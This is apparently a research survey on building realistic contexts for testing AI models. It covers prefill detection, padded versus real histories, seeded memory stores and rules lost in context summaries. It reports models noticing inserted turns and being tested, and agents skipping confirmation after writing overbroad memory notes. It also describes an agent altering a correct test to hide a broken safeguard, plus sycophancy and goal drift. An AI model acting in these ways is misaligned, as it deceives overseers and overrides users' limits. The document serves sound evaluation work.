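A model can also respond differently to text it did not write, even if it says nothing about it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured this through entropy, which is close to zero when a model is nearly certain of the next token and rises as the model spreads its probability over more tokens. Five open models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all five sets of answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, showed no such gap, and neither did assistants with around two billion parameters. The gap was largest in models with around 70 billion.

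Part of the effect seems to come from surprise. The models have an internal signal for how unexpected the latest token was, and entropy rose when the researchers artificially increased that signal. The model's plans also matter. When an assistant model is asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, it typically settles on one before writing anything. If the researchers began its answer with "Haggis is", the next few hundred tokens had higher entropy than when the question had been about haggis from the start.

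A constructed history in another model's words can leave a model less certain than a history in its own words would. At the same temperature, it will choose unusual continuations more often. A test could therefore find rare failures that wouldn't occur in a real run, or underestimate failures that the model would repeat with confidence. An exact copy of the model's own run avoids this, because the model's uncertainty depends only on the text.

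Explicit reports seem to work differently. When G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B whether the opening of its answer had been prefilled, it gave "yes" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 in the five topics where short prefills triggered detection. They then replaced the model's internal record of the user's question with the record from a question that matched the prefill, so that an answer about haggis, for example, now followed a question about haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. The replacement worked even after the answer was complete, which suggests that the model checks its answer against its original intention only when asked. None of the effect passed through the internal signals that track surprise and entropy.

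Two separate mechanisms would help explain why detection and resistance did not always occur together in the preference test, although that test used different and mostly newer models. G. and Lindsey caution that their models were well behind the leading ones and that their prompts were simple. They didn't study agents, whose contexts mix the model's own words with large amounts of text from files and tools.

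### Making a constructed history harder to notice

The best-supported way to reduce detection is to write the prefix in the tested model's own style. Wang and colleagues had each model write the inserted text itself, with five of its own ordinary answers as examples. Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. Sonnet 4.5's fell from 89% to 4% for thinking tampering and from 66% to 3% for direct answers. Resistance fell less, as expected if it depends mainly on content.

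How the imitation is done matters. In the test with 198 conversations, the researchers also told one model to write in another's style, and several of the tested models found these replies slightly more suspicious than plain replacements. Real examples of the target model's writing may make the difference, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. Both also used short texts. Convincingly imitating hundreds of agent steps, including the model's habits in using tools and recovering from errors, is harder.

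Cleaning up the formatting takes less work. Testers can inspect the raw requests instead of the transcript viewer and remove anything that appears only in inserted messages. The experiment with hidden tags confirms that removing such artifacts can change the results, but finding one doesn't rule out others.

A third approach, used by Souly and colleagues, lets the tested model write all its own turns. To make the setting more convincing, they inspected the requests Claude Code sends and copied its system prompt, tools and way of managing context. Sonnet 4.5 compared the resulting transcripts with those from ordinary Petri and judged theirs less like a test 74% of the time. The simulating model could also return to an earlier point and try again if the tested model refused or mentioned being tested. This reduces the suspicion visible in the final version of a run, partly by discarding the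 versions where it appeared, so they also reported results across all versions. Opus 4.5 Preview still mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning, and Sonnet 4.5 in 26.5%. The main limitation is that this approach can produce a history of ongoing misconduct only if the model misbehaves on its own, and none of the four models did.

When testers can't avoid inserting turns, Wang and colleagues recommend measuring prefill awareness in the same experiment and reporting detection and resistance separately. These measurements show when a result may depend on the model noticing the inserted turns, though they don't make those turns less conspicuous. A tester who can't obtain real misconduct for comparison can still ask the model whether it wrote the turns in its own ordinary runs. On the software tasks, this check showed that Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost by default.

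## Experiments comparing padded and coherent long contexts

Testers who mainly need a long context often add filler instead of writing a history, a practice called padding. The method comes from tests of whether a model can find one fact in a long text. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) hides a fact, such as a seven-digit number, among essays or repeated sentences and adds filler until the context reaches the chosen length. A padded context can be as long as a year-old chat, but nothing in it led to the current request.

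### Filler and history at the same length

Each of these passages has 24 words:

- Repeated text: "The grass is green. The sky is blue. The grass is green. The sky is blue."
- Unrelated document: "The lighthouse burned whale oil. Its keeper rowed out each morning. He trimmed the wick first. Then he logged every ship that passed overnight."
- Shuffled document: "Then he logged every ship that passed overnight. The lighthouse burned whale oil. He trimmed the wick first. Its keeper rowed out each morning."

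A 24-word history could consist of a user's request, "Draft a reply to Dana, but never email clients without asking me", and the assistant's answer, "The draft is ready and I have not sent it. Shall I?"

Suppose the next message is "Send Dana the invoice." After any of the fillers, the model has no information about the user or Dana. After the history, it has a rule to follow, an example of itself following that rule, and some idea of who Dana is. Padding can show how the model handles a request late in a long context, but not whether it remembers to ask first.

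### How much the kind of filler matters

In *Context Rot* (2025), a report from the AI retrieval company Chroma, Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models to see whether the kind of filler matters as well as its length. They filled contexts with essays or research papers and inserted one sentence that answered a question, such as what writing advice the author had received from a college classmate. They ran one version with the filler in its original order and another with its sentences shuffled at random, which kept the topic and length but removed the flow of ideas.

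All 18 models were better at finding the inserted sentence in shuffled text than in a coherent essay, although one might expect it to stand out more where it interrupts an argument. The report leaves the cause open. The experiment tested only the ability to find a single sentence, and neither version was a conversation. If a logical flow makes the surrounding text harder to ignore, a real conversation history might be even harder, but the experiment didn't test that.

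*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) compared the effects of different kinds of padding on agents in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that require several tool calls, with harmless counterparts. The padding was up to 200,000 tokens long and consisted of random tokens, fiction, descriptions of other tasks, or articles and textbooks related to the type of task. On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano completed the most with fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens and other tasks. Grok 4 Fast refused so many harmful tasks that the kind of padding made little difference.

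The model did better with coherent text than with random text here, the reverse of what Chroma found, but the two studies disordered their text differently. Chroma shuffled sentences, which are still English, whereas this study used random tokens, which form a jumble of word fragments. The filler made of other tasks included harmful requests, and the researchers had to tell the model to ignore everything except the main task. The model may have done worst with this filler because of the competing instructions.

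Random tokens had opposite effects on the two models' refusals. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of padding. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to half its starting rate according to the results section. By then it also scored zero on the harmless tasks, so it hadn't simply become more willing to help with harm. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the added refusals were unrelated to safety training. They note that real contexts might contain code or tool logs, which they did not test.

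Padding also lets a tester vary where the task appears in the context. Both models got worse more slowly when the filler came before the task than when it came after. Filler before the task resembles an agent receiving a new job after a lot of earlier work. Filler after the task resembles an agent deep into a job, except that in a real run the text after the task would be the agent's own work on it. Chroma tried 11 positions for its inserted sentence and found no notable difference, so the effect of position may depend on having to carry out a task rather than look up a fact.

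### Length and dilution

Adding filler makes the context longer and the relevant part a smaller share of it. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated these effects in safety classifiers, models that screen text for harmful content. They surrounded a harmful passage with Wikipedia text in one condition and repeated the passage until it filled the same length in the other.

As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the average detection rate of 13 classifiers fell from 76% to 25% with Wikipedia filler, but only from 85% to 68% with copies of the harmful text. Dilution therefore seems to account for most of the decline. The copies are an imperfect control, though, because each one gives the classifier another chance to detect the harm, which could hide part of the effect of length.

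The tester chooses how much filler to add. Placing one harmful message in 30,000 words of filler imitates an agent run with a single bad step reasonably well, but it poorly imitates a conversation that has become dangerous over hundreds of messages, because much of that conversation's text is evidence of the danger. A padded test would probably understate how well the classifier catches such conversations.

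### The model's own earlier turns

Filler usually replaces the whole history, including the model's own replies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured the effect of those replies. They gave five models tasks such as writing code or solving math problems, with the details spread over several user messages. They then replayed each conversation with the same user messages, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again.

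Replacing the model's replies with "Acknowledged" raised the average score across 2,973 conversations from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because this also shortened the context, the researchers took 264 of the conversations and repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. Scores in these conversations rose by 0.069 with the short replacements and 0.068 with the long ones, so the gain came from removing what the model had written rather than from shortening the context. A tester who padded these conversations would have slightly overestimated how well the models do in real ones.

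The effect varied widely across tasks. Replacing the replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required function calls and lowered them by 0.133 on coding tasks, where earlier drafts may have been useful. On tasks with a simple pass or fail, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. About 58% of the replacements changed nothing, but in 64% of the conversations at least one replacement helped. Some of these conversations might have improved on any rerun, because the researchers had selected them for low scores. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation barely predicted whether it mattered, so a tester can't safely keep the last few turns and pad the rest.

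An agent can also follow the pattern of its earlier turns. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that agents strayed further from the goal in their system prompt after a longer first phase of work. To test whether distance from the system prompt caused this, the researchers replaced that phase with one user message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift no longer grew in the same way, so they concluded that distance was not a significant factor. A test padded with repeated tokens would therefore have missed most of the drift. The replacement also removed the alternation of turns, which could have mattered too. In a further comparison, GPT-4o mini kept to its goal better when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's earlier work than when it continued its own.

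Completing ordinary tasks first can also make an agent safer. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven open models a harmful request, either at the start of a session or after up to 20 ordinary tasks such as checking a bank balance. Every model was safer after 20 tasks, by 9 to 52 percentage points. The researchers then replaced the users' requests, the agents' replies or both. The table shows how often four of the models avoided harm.

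| What came before the harmful request | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 4B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% | 53% | 62% | 83% |
| 20 real tasks with the agent's own replies | 62% | 67% | 75% | 92% |
| Real requests, canned agreement as replies | 86% | 72% | 76% | 90% |
| Real requests, random text as replies | 80% | 76% | 82% | 94% |
| Random text as requests, real replies | 26% | 73% | 69% | 85% |
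| Random text on both sides | 36% | 77% | 72% | 85% |

Random replies made all four models look safer than they were with their real histories. Random requests made three of them look less safe, and Llama 3.3 70B looked almost as unsafe as it did at the start of a session. The comparison keeps the number of turns fixed but not the number of tokens, because a canned reply is much shorter than a real series of tool calls.

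Canned replies also led some models to stop using tools. After 20 canned replies, Llama 3.1 8B's score on a separate test of tool use fell from 78% to 50%, but after 20 real tasks it rose from 79% to 87%. A model that has stopped calling tools can do less harm with them, which may explain part of its apparent safety. This loss of tool use can't explain why Llama 3.3 70B became much safer, because that model still used tools almost as well as before (84%, down from 86%).

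Even the real histories here were not fully coherent. The models wrote their own replies, but the 20 tasks were drawn at random and did not depend on one another.

### Comparing a full history with a reset

A tester who sees odd behavior late in a conversation needs to know whether the conversation caused it. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) interviewed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as though the models were therapy clients. The models described their training as a painful childhood, with themes such as punishment, shame and fear of replacement. The researchers used a reset to test whether these stories built up over the session or were available from the start.

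In half of 200 sessions, each answer stayed in the context for the next question, while in the other half, every question came in a fresh context. The experiment also varied whether the interview was framed as therapy and how warm the interviewer was. Coders who did not know the condition counted how many of 11 themes appeared in each answer.

Over whole sessions, history made little difference. The full-history sessions scored 0.13 standard deviations higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.41. Answers to the opening question averaged 2.33 themes in both conditions, which shows that the themes did not need a history to appear. (The match itself is unsurprising, since neither condition has any history at that point.)

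The difference emerged later, as the number of themes rose by 0.044 per question with a full history and fell by 0.037 with resets. The fall probably reflects the questions themselves, since later ones may prompt fewer such themes, but comparing the two conditions removes that influence. The gap of 0.081 per question adds up to about 0.8 themes after ten questions. On the eleventh question, ChatGPT and Grok produced many more themes with a history than without one, whereas Gemini produced about as many either way. Khadangi and colleagues conclude that history amplifies the pattern but doesn't create it.

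A reset removes both the length of the history and its content, so this design can't say which of them did the amplifying. Adding a padded condition of the same length would separate them:

full history − reset = (padding − reset) + (full history − padding).

The first difference on the right is the effect of having a long context at all, and the second is the effect of what the history says. Both can be roughly estimated from the agent results above, using random text on both sides as the padding. For Llama 3.3 70B, safety rose by 38 points, 12 from having earlier turns at all and 26 from their content. For Qwen3.5 9B, having earlier turns added 24 points and their content subtracted 10, for a net gain of 14. A tester who ran only the padded condition would have underestimated Llama's safety and overestimated Qwen's.

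### Commitments, relevance and the direction of error

The rule about Dana's emails is a commitment, something in the history that limits what the model should do now. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tests such rules in short and long histories, with the safety rule either restated in the current task or given only earlier. With a long history and a restated rule, GPT-5.5 completed 88.7% of tasks safely. When the rule appeared only in the history, safe completions fell by 12.4 percentage points and unsafe completions rose by 11.4.

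The paper compares this drop with the equivalent drop in short histories and finds that, overall, longer ones make earlier rules harder to apply. A padded test that puts the rule next to the request would report about 89% for a system whose rate in the other situation is about 76%. (A harness that summarizes the history may lose the rule entirely, which is a different failure.)

Real histories also contain material that is almost relevant, such as abandoned drafts and instructions the user has since changed. Chroma imitated this by adding sentences that nearly answered the question, for example advice from a college professor when the question was about advice from a classmate. One such sentence lowered performance by causing confusion that unrelated filler would not have caused. Four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the context.

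When a failure depends on the content of the history, padded tests tend to make systems look better than they are, as they did with goal drift, overlooked rules and near-miss information. The evidence does not support a fixed correction, because padding sometimes makes systems look worse. Filler can cause problems itself, as random tokens did for GPT-4.1-nano, or leave out ordinary work that makes an agent more careful, as it did for Llama 3.3 70B. Most of these experiments used short conversations, independent tasks or documents, so the size of the error for a coherent history of 1,000 messages has not been measured. That includes chats with delusional users, where earlier messages may matter most.

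## Experiments with seeded memory stores

To test an assistant in its second year with the same person, a tester needs a memory store that looks a year old. The tester can write one by hand in minutes, but it might differ from what the system would have written.

### How assistants keep and read memories

Many systems use a model to pick out facts worth keeping, such as "is vegetarian", and store each one as a short entry. The system should edit or delete an entry when it is no longer true. Other systems condense information about the user into a profile, keep past chats and make them searchable, or have an agent write notes to itself in ordinary files.

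How a system reads its memory back depends on how the memory is stored. The harness can insert a short profile or note into every new conversation. For long lists and old chats, it typically searches for the entries closest in meaning to the user's latest message and inserts only those. Some file-based agents open their notes directly, without a search step. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared nine memory systems, most of which kept the original conversations in some form. ChatGPT was one of three that kept only a compressed version, so anything left out of that version was lost.

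A tester can seed a memory store by writing the entries directly, but this tests only how the model uses them. Writing conversations and letting the system extract its own entries also tests the extraction, but takes more work.

### Synthetic histories with many sessions

Two benchmarks from 2024 set the pattern for such conversations. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee et al., 2024) introduced LoCoMo, which was built from chats between two simulated people. Each began as a persona of four or five sentences, which GPT-3.5 expanded. Another model wrote each person a timeline of up to 25 dated events over 6 to 12 months and linked events that led to others, such as getting a dog and then having a playdate with the neighbor's dog. The two then chatted over as many as 35 sessions, drawing on summaries and observations from earlier ones. Human editors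 fixed contradictions and checked the conversations against the timelines.

LoCoMo scores aren't always comparable, because the dataset has changed. The first version had 50 conversations averaging 300 turns and 9,000 tokens. The conference version of *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2024) gives averages of 600 turns and 16,000 tokens. The experiments in *AMA* (2026) used only 10 conversations.

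LoCoMo's speakers are both people, so it has no assistant whose replies could go wrong. Wu and colleagues wanted histories of someone using an assistant, and built them in stages:

1. They listed 164 attributes of a user, from commuting to pets, and had a model write a background for an imaginary person around each one.
2. The model proposed questions and answers. Experts kept about 5% of them, after heavy rewriting, and broke each answer into statements such as "I bought a new car last month".
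3. Two models acted out a chat in which the user reveals the statement in passing, perhaps while asking about car insurance. Editors revised about 70% of these chats.
4. Software shuffled them among unrelated chats, half of them simulated and half from two public collections, and gave every session a date.

The tester knows where each answer is and can make the history any length. The two standard versions are about 115,000 and 1.5 million tokens long. But apart from the planted facts, the history doesn't describe any particular person. When a question doesn't depend on dates, the software assigns the sessions random dates in May 2023, so a history of 500 sessions has about 16 a day.

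Later benchmarks used longer histories and checked the memory store more often. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10 to 20 years of each user's life in 1,500 to 2,600 turns, and checked the store after every session instead of once at the end. A fixed history can't reflect the consequences of the agent's own replies, so *AMemGym* (2026) replaces the script with a simulated user who follows a planned sequence of life changes and responds to what the agent says. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), a test of sycophancy, keeps the assistant's past replies scripted but makes them helpful, supportive or critical. Testers can then see whether agreeable replies in the history lead to agreeable replies later, though only for past behavior that the prompt dictated.

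Most of this material is still synthetic because of privacy concerns. *DyadMem* (2026) generated every interaction with language models to avoid using private logs. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) uses real logs indirectly. Its pipeline distills personas and relationships from a month of real chats between people and fictional characters, then writes new dialogues from the distilled versions, so the raw logs never reach the generator.

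### Real users' context and synthetic context

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared the two directly. For two weeks, American college students asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions. The 38 students in the analysis each sent an average of 90 queries in one continuous conversation, and the conversations averaged 34,416 tokens. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice. The requests came from forum posts whose writers had behaved badly, according to other members, and each ended with a question like "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o graded the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

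Each model answered without context and with three kinds of context: a participant's real conversation, an equally long string of unrelated synthetic chats on factual questions and writing tasks, and a memory profile distilled from the real conversation. The table shows how often three of the models were sycophantic without context, and how many percentage points each kind of context added.

| Model | No context | Synthetic chats | Real chats | Profile from real chats |
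|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | no significant change |

For GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, synthetic chats that contained nothing about the user had almost the same effect as the user's own chats. The Llama comparison is less reliable because the model produced gibberish with some contexts. The researchers excluded 55% of the synthetic contexts and 38% of the real ones, so the two results describe different subsets. Real chats added only 2 points for Claude Sonnet 4, while profiles added 33. Neither changed GPT 5.1 significantly.

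The profiles contained less text than the chats but had a much larger effect on three of the five models. They also came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect the instruction may matter more than the information in the profile. Giving the models the same instruction with an empty profile would have tested this. Either way, a tester who uses a long synthetic conversation to simulate a product with a memory profile could miss most of the sycophancy.

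A second experiment shows where the real person matters. Participants rated how closely a model's explanations of ten political topics matched their own views, on a four-point scale. Adding their chats made no significant difference on average. The match was closer, by a quarter to half a point, for participants whose politics the model could infer very accurately than for those it could not infer at all. A synthetic history can only reproduce this effect if the invented user has consistent opinions that show through in ordinary requests, which randomly assembled chats don't provide. (The researchers did not test synthetic context here.)

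Even the real context was partly artificial. The other four models read replies that GPT 4.1 Mini had written, and the profiles came from a simple published method because commercial products' memory features aren't available through their APIs.

### What the system would have written

Wu and colleagues measured how much information commercial products lost when saving conversations to memory. In August 2024, annotators typed short histories of three to six sessions into ChatGPT and another assistant, Coze, then asked 97 questions in new chats. GPT-4o answered 92% correctly when it could read the whole history. ChatGPT, using the same model, answered 58% correctly from memory, and Coze answered 33%. Coze mostly failed to record facts that came up indirectly. ChatGPT usually recorded them immediately, but often altered them in later sessions as it compressed its notes. The products may have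 improved since, but Chen and colleagues found the same weaknesses in extraction and updating in dedicated memory systems more than a year later.

The table lists errors about an imaginary user, Barbara. The first three are adapted from examples in *HaluMem*, the fourth is the kind that Coze made, and the last is a plausible duplicate.

| What happened in the chats | Entry a tester would write | What the system might leave |
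|---|---|---|
| Barbara is now fascinated by parrots, which she used to dislike | Likes parrots | Dislikes parrots |
| The assistant calls her friend Mark, and she says Joseph | Friend: Joseph | Friend: Mark |
| Her health had improved, but is now poor | Health: poor | Health: good |
| She mentions a new car while asking about insurance | Owns a new car | Nothing |
| She asks for short answers in March and again in June | Prefers short answers | Two entries, worded differently |

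Suppose Barbara asks whether to join a week-long mountain hike. A sensible model using the tester's store would urge caution and pass the test, but the same model using the system's own store would encourage her to go, because that store lists her as being in good health.

Missing entries can also make a real system fail less often than a seeded one. Suppose the model fails 80% of the time with a particular entry and 1% of the time without it. If the real system writes the entry half the time, it fails about 40% of the time, but a tester who always plants the entry measures 80%.

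Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Trap* that the wording also matters. They let agents write their own notes. An agent asked for confirmation during a minor chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, and the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the job and wrote a note. In a new session, it faced a high-stakes task, such as changing a payment, where checking first would have revealed a problem. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without checking in under 1% of runs. With their notes, Sonnet did so in 66–81% of runs and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the set of tasks.

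The researchers also gave the agents the raw transcript of the chore instead of the note, and the two models acted unsafely in 10–60% of runs. On tasks with a single decision, notes caused 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions as transcripts. On tasks where the agent worked through a batch of decisions, notes and transcripts led to about the same number of unsafe actions for Sonnet 4.6. The gap between notes and transcripts was larger in a test of cheating. Agents spent ten sessions legitimately updating outdated software tests, then encountered a correct test that was failing because a security check or other safeguard was broken. Sonnet 5 altered the test to hide the fault in 82% of runs with its own notes, 1% with transcripts and 3% with no memory.

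The notes often dropped the limits on what the user had said. A grader judged 93% of 599 notes to be broader than the original instruction. One read, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A tester writing this entry by hand would probably have mentioned the file cleanup, and might have seen far fewer failures. The grader's ratings didn't consistently predict unsafe actions, so checking notes for excessive breadth isn't a reliable substitute for running the test. Liang and colleagues mostly tested Claude models, on scenarios designed to expose the problem, and each note entered the context automatically. In a store with a year of entries, a search might never return the note.

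### Stores that grow

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens as memory entries accumulate. Counting violations over time is a misleading way to measure memory's effect. When they ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations rose with or without memory because the messages were becoming more sensitive.

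The researchers kept the test requests fixed and varied only the store. A memory system processed the first 200 interactions of a stream, then the first 400, and so on. At each point the researchers ran the same 40 requests against the saved store without letting the agent add to it, and again with no memory. A violation counted only if it occurred with memory, didn't occur without it, and contained material traceable to the store. Two of the streams were synthetic, with about 4,000 interactions each, and were set in a medical practice and a university registrar's office. The rest came from real Enron mailboxes.

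For most of the eight memory designs, violations rose as the store grew. Designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of 30–50% on the synthetic streams, while one that kept only recent messages stayed mostly at 10–20%. Rates were lower on the Enron mail, but the trend and the ranking of designs were the same, which is good evidence that both hold for real content as well as synthetic. The researchers stress-tested the designs with requests that had caused violations in a pilot run, so the rates are not estimates of everyday risk. With a random sample of requests, violations were less frequent but still rose as the store grew.

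The order of events mattered less than their content. Violations still rose for several designs when the interactions were shuffled, though shuffling greatly reduced violations for one design that stores memories in a tree. For testing most of these designs, an imprecise timeline is probably good enough.

These stores included the systems' own mistakes, because each system wrote its entries from the stream. In one case, a summarizer turned two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. If a tester had entered the two payments as separate facts, the store would not have contained that range.

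### Which results carry over

A failure with a seeded store shows that the model can misuse such an entry when it has one. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models stored memories and found a median failure rate of 97% on tests of sycophancy and 53% on tests of whether details from one part of a user's life leaked into an unrelated request. These results, and comparisons between models reading identical stores, don't depend on how the entries got there. They don't measure how often models fail in use, though, because a product may rarely write such entries. Passing with a clean store is weaker evidence, because the store a product writes may contain errors.

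How a memory reaches the model can change even these results. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Gemini with the same text, a preference for insecure coding habits, placed either in memory or in an ordinary prompt. The share of code with vulnerabilities rose by 11.0 to 15.3 percentage points when the text was in memory and by 7.0 to 8.3 points when it was in the user's prompt. The models also warned about security much more often when the text was in the prompt. A tester who pastes memories into the prompt may therefore see a more careful assistant than users get.

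Running synthetic conversations through the product's own memory writer, as Wu and colleagues did by hand, preserves the system's errors and its way of delivering memories. However, this method still fills the store before using it. *DolphinBench* (2026) acknowledges that alternating the two would better represent continuous use, where an assistant's mistake can become a memory that it later relies on.

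## Experiments on what context summaries lose

An agent can also lose information within a single session. After compaction, it works from a summary, which may describe the task well but omit a rule the user gave on the first day.

### How compaction works

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual steps of compaction. After each of the agent's turns, the harness checks whether the number of tokens used has reached a limit, typically 90–95% of the context window. If it has, the harness prompts the model to summarize its work, then starts a fresh context containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. In their experiments, they prompt the model to state what the agent has done, which files it is changing, what comes next, and which of the user's requests and constraints should persist.

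Some harnesses compact the context much earlier, because models get worse as it grows. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from Anthropic to compact at 5,000–20,000 tokens for some kinds of work and at 50,000–100,000 for more complex tasks.

Harnesses also differ in what they keep word for word. Most preserve the system prompt, and some keep the latest turns or the files the agent is working on. The agent can recover its code, test results and progress notes from disk. But an instruction the user typed into the chat often exists nowhere else, so it survives only if the summary repeats it.

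Summaries have little room for such details. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026), four open models summarized histories of different lengths. As the history grew from about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens, the average summary grew only from about 1,000 to 3,000, which is about 3% of the longest history. Asking for a very detailed summary instead of a concise one barely changed this.

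In a long run, the harness compacts the context repeatedly. The second summary covers the first one and whatever has happened since, so if the first left out a rule, the second can't restore the rule unless the user has repeated it or the agent has come across it in a file.

### Forcing a compaction in a test

Suppose a product compacts its context into a summary at 900,000 tokens and a test ends at 50,000. The agent can read the user's original instructions at every step of the test, so even a perfect result doesn't show how it behaves once it has only a summary. In use, the agent may spend most of a three-week run working from summaries.

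A tester can lower the limit so that the harness compacts sooner. Salle and colleagues did this with limits between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Alternatively, the tester can build a history of the chosen length, run the summarizer on it directly and continue from the result. This gives more control over what comes before the compaction, and the tester can continue the same history with and without a summary. (A saved snapshot taken just before a compaction allows the same comparison for a real run.)

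Neither method exactly reproduces a compaction in normal use. Salle and colleagues set limits at only 16–38% of the window for models that can read a million tokens. Shorter histories are easier to summarize. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), summaries of 10,000-token agent histories kept up to about 90% of the users' rules, but with the same open models, summaries of 100,000-token histories kept at most 36%. A low limit therefore probably makes each summary better than in normal use, but it also leads to more summaries.

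Cim and colleagues summarized the same text ten times and found that the summaries varied in length and content, usually more for longer histories. For 96,000-token histories, the standard deviation of the summary's length was between 43% and 172% of the average, depending on the model. If only some summaries of a history contain a rule, a tester needs several summaries, and several continuations from each, to estimate how often the agent breaks the rule.

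### Good scores with missing rules

Salle and colleagues gave four models long tasks from three benchmarks, using the same harness, OpenCode, for all of them. In PaperBench the agent reproduces a machine-learning paper, in ProgramBench it rebuilds a program that it can run but whose source code it can't see, and in PostTrainBench it trains a small language model.

Compacting more often made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest token limit and two at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored about 0.60 out of 1 on PaperBench when the limit was 260,000 tokens or more, and 0.38 when it was 160,000. Its ProgramBench scores stayed about the same. The PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely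 compacted. The researchers ran each configuration only twice per task, on three papers and two programs, so they could have missed small effects.

The scores don't measure whether the summaries kept the rules. ProgramBench forbids agents to copy the reference program or use the internet, and requires an original implementation. The prompt states these three rules once, at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 graded whether each summary restated them. One of the researchers labeled 110 summaries without seeing the grades, and the labels mostly matched. The table also shows how often the models compacted their context at the lowest limit.

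| Model | Compactions per run | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.7 | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.51 | 0% |

The first summary in a run omitted 0.9 rules on average, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. Part of this rise may come from the mix of models. Opus 4.6 keeps the most rules but compacts least often, so it contributes few of the late summaries. The summaries omitted these rules even though the summarizing prompt asked for constraints.

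To see what happens with real users, Salle and colleagues took 44 coding sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of people's sessions with coding agents. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, and a grader checked whether the next summary kept them. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints according to this grader, and about 75% according to a stricter grader from another company.

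Summaries dropped 6% of the specifications of what to build, such as a warning the program should display. They dropped 36% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% of limits on what the agent could change. Some of these categories are small (the 36% is 14 of 39 instructions), but the second grader also found much higher losses in the last two categories than in the first.

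Both results make sense if the model mainly keeps what it needs to continue, which is how Salle and colleagues explain them. The agent needs the goal and the current state of the work, and can recover much of the rest from its files. It can finish the program without remembering that it must not use the internet. The benchmark scores the finished program, so forgetting the rule doesn't lower the score, and an agent that cheats as a result might score higher.

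### Planting rules before a compaction

SWE-chat shows what users' summaries lost, but a tester can't change its rules or histories. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 rules, such as a ban on sending emails for the user. In each of three settings, they added each rule to the first user message of 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens, which made 750 cases per summarizer. Each chat history joined an average of 128 conversations from a public dataset, each tool-use history joined about seven agent runs, and each research history was a single run. The table shows how often two of the models kept the rule with each of two summarizing prompts. One prompt is Anthropic's. The other, from Pi, has a heading for constraints, and the personal assistant OpenClaw uses it.

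| Summarizer | Chat | Tool use | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 1.3% | 18.5% | 8.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 0.0% | 36.3% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 28.3% | 53.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 6.7% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini did better than the open model even though its histories were more than twice as long. However, it was tested on only 300 cases per setting. The Pi prompt helped a lot in two settings and hurt GPT-5.4-mini in the third, so a test that uses the wrong summarizing prompt can make a product look better or worse than it is.

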